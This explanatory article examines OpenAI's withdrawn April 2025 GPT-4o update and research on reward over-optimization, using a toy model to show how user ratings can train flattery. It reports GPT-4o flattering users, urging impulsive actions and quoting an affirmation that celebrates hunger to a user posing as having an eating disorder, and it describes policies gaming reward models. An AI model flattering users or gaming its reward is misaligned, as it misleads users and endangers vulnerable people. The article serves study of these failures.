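In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so ratings were plentiful and random error was probably not the main problem.

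### The update and its withdrawal

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published at the end of April, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on "short-term feedback". It gave a much more detailed account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

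Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In a test that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT's replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

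OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, including ones for correct, helpful and safe answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, as had the five Stockfish changes that Stockfish's developers later removed together.

The update did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but its release tests didn't measure it. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

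OpenAI knew directly what it had changed, how the tests came out and why it released the update, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its early assessment is that the changes, in combination, "may have played a part" in the flattery. It believes they weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports a comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from it.

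OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the live tests look good and the evidence against the model is only qualitative. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would give hands-on testing more weight. It planned to have volunteers try some models before release.

### Why more ratings would not have helped

Suppose every answer has a quality q and a degree of flattery f, each with a variance of 1. In ordinary answers they have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because careful answers also tend to be warm. Users respond a little to quality and more to flattery, although flattery does them some harm:

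rating = 0.1q + 0.3f

true value = q − 0.5f

Among ordinary answers, ratings have a correlation of about +0.24 with true value. A developer who compared ratings with expert judgements would conclude that ratings are a weak but useful signal, which is correct for choosing between ordinary answers. The higher-rated of two such answers has a true value that is on average 0.12 above that of a random answer.

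But training can also change quality and flattery separately. If both are equally easy to change, the step that raises the rating fastest changes each in proportion to its weight in the rating, so q rises by 0.1 and f by 0.3. The rating then goes up by 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.1, while the true value changes by

0.1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05

The correlation was positive because flattering answers were usually also good ones. Once the model learns to add a compliment to whatever it was going to write, more flattering answers are no longer better.

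More ratings make a harmful update more likely. If each rating also contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer estimates the two weights from the ratings, a step along the estimated weights lowers the true value about 63% of the time with 100 ratings and more than 99.9% of the time with 10,000. A live test that counts thumbs-up ratings would not reveal the mistake either, because the worse model gets better ratings.

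### Over-optimization of reward models

Developers often train a model on scores from a *reward model*, a network that has learned to predict people's judgements, rather than on the judgements themselves. If this training goes on too long, the scores keep rising while true quality falls. This *over-optimization* was already well known when Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) became the first to measure it carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

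Because human judgements are expensive, the experiment replaced them with scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated those scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and most of the labels were used to train smaller reward models. The experiment then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* (sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score).

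The true reward rose, peaked and fell, while the measured reward kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model (the quantity that a KL penalty limits), the true reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

With best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward fell less. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

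Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model would make the true reward rise more slowly than the measured one, but it cannot explain why the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues mainly blame systematic errors that appear as answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

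More data helped in these experiments. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance, and as the number grew beyond that, the true reward rose further and fell less. But Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the labels came from the true reward, because with human labels there is also a gap between what people choose and what they want. More ratings help a reward model predict ratings more accurately, but they don't narrow that gap.

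Training a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for these methods. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

#### How far a given amount of data can take a model

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers should optimize with a given number of comparisons, M. Their theory treats training as choosing among answers whose quality is normally distributed. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the expected best of n normal draws grows only in proportion to √(log n). A limit K on the KL divergence caps the gain as well, so that roughly

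best true gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, therefore raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. Letting the model move much further than log M adds nothing and risks over-optimization.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth. For the smallest reward models trained on its labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Those data were not enough to distinguish √(log M) from log M, but √(log M) fit the results with larger reward models better.

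The pattern persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise made 33.6% of the labels differ from the true ranking. The chance of a wrong label was highest when two answers were nearly equal in quality. Users who consistently prefer flattery produce errors that don't cancel out as random ones do. In the invented example, ratings put about 42% of pairs in the wrong order even without random noise. The more flattering answer gets the higher rating in every one of those pairs, so the errors all push training toward flattery.

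### Why rare, huge errors are worse

A KL limit is the usual protection against over-optimization. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this protection can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of an error larger than t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution it shrinks more slowly, for example as 1/t³.

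If a policy gains one point of average measured reward purely from answers that the reward model overrates by t points or more, those answers must make up about 1/t of its output. The table shows how far the policy has to move from the starting model to produce them that often.

| Error, t | Share of answers | KL, normal errors | KL, heavy-tailed errors | Rényi, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
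| 10 | 10% | 5.0 | 0.37 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 50 | 0.082 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 0.013 | 6.9 |

With normal errors, gaining a point this way takes much more KL divergence than shifting the whole distribution of rewards up by a point, which needs only 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1. Part of that shift also comes from better answers. With heavy-tailed errors, the KL divergence needed to gain a point this way falls toward zero as the errors get larger. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high measured reward within any KL limit while its answers are, on average, no better than before.

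The last column uses the Rényi divergence of order 2, which penalizes large increases in the probability of individual answers more heavily than the KL divergence does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested Rényi penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They created heavy tails by raising the reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping their signs, so the ranking of answers stayed the same. A stronger reward model supplied the "true" reward. The true reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties.

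That comparison somewhat favours the Rényi penalties. Zhang and colleagues multiplied every penalty by the same coefficient, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is always at least as large as the KL divergence, so the Rényi runs had a tighter limit. Some of their stability may come from staying closer to the starting model.

Heavy tails may be uncommon in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. Zhang and colleagues say the same about commonly used reward models on ordinary prompts, but they also trained a policy to find nonsensical token strings that earned abnormally high scores.

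Kwa and colleagues proved that even when a reward's errors have light tails, weakening the KL penalty leads to ever better answers only if those errors are also independent of the true value. They suspect that dependent errors explain why the true reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Flattery looks like the same problem. A thumbs-up counts the same however pleased the user is, so the raw ratings cannot have heavy tails, but a mild preference for flattery shared by many users is enough to train the model to flatter.

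### Ratings that improved models

User ratings can still be useful. OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If users mostly object to broken code or an unanswered question, training to avoid thumbs-down ratings should improve the model. In a video recommender system, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that training on direct user signals increased watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for a reward model. But these are gains in engagement, which the signals measure almost directly, and they do not show that people were better off.

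The closest parallel to the GPT-4o update is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025), which describes training a chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, hearts users can add to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. People who gave more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. A reward model trained on a million examples predicted how the rate of reactions would change across ten versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. But none of those versions had been directly optimized for the reactions.

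Han and colleagues then trained three versions, keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed and varying the weight on predicted Love reactions.

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Small drop in helpfulness score, drop in safety score |
| 0.3 | +28% | Larger drop in helpfulness score, similar drop in safety score |

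The changes in reactions were measured in live tests with at least a million prompts per version, while reward models produced the helpfulness and safety scores. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. With too much optimization, the model began to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because users often give a heart when they say goodbye.

Love and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, yet putting more weight on Love lowered the helpfulness score. We would expect this from the invented example, although Han and colleagues offer another explanation, that optimizing for Love leaves less room to optimize for anything else. They preferred the version with a weight of 0.1. Whether that version was better for users overall depends on how much a heart is worth compared with a small loss of helpfulness and safety, which cannot be determined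 from the live test.

### Safeguards

According to *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Developers who use it anyway can limit the damage in several ways.

Developers can combine ratings with other rewards, but the weights matter. Suppose the main reward in the invented example is 0.3q − 0.1f, which rewards quality and penalizes flattery. Training still reduces flattery if ratings make up less than a quarter of the combined reward, but increases it above that share. At one half, a training step adds 0.2 to quality and 0.1 to flattery, so the true value still improves, but by less than half as much as with the main reward alone. A developer who looked only at overall quality would see an improvement and might miss the growing flattery. OpenAI described this kind of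 shift when it said the update weakened a reward that had been holding sycophancy in check.

Another option is to limit how far the model moves from its starting point, for example with a KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that with an ordinary reward model, training did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty was unnecessary with a reward model trained to score unfamiliar answers conservatively. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting point, though they caution that this may depend on their settings.

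A KL limit may also fail to prevent flattery, because a model can become much more flattering without moving far from the starting model. If the starting model flatters in 10% of its answers, raising this to 50% takes a KL divergence of about 0.5. That is less than the 0.64 for choosing the best of four answers, which is a mild form of optimization. A limit strict enough to prevent the flattery would also rule out much useful training.

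Retraining the reward model on new judgements of the model's latest answers helps correct its errors on unfamiliar answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k such rounds adds βd log k to the true reward. But if the raters giving the new judgements still prefer flattery, the retrained reward model will continue to reward it.

Developers can also measure the suspected side effect directly, which takes far fewer answers than testing whether the model has become worse overall. In the invented example, one training step raises flattery by 0.3 and lowers true value by 0.05. Detecting the rise in flattery with 80% power takes about 175 answers from each model, while detecting the loss of value takes about 4,700, even if value is measured without error.

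Someone has to suspect flattery before they can test for it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook, describes over-optimized models as producing nonsensical text, which anyone would notice. GPT-4o's answers, however, were fluent, and many users liked them. The only warning before the release came from a few testers who could not say exactly what was wrong. This is a reason to let such testers delay a release while someone works out what to measure.
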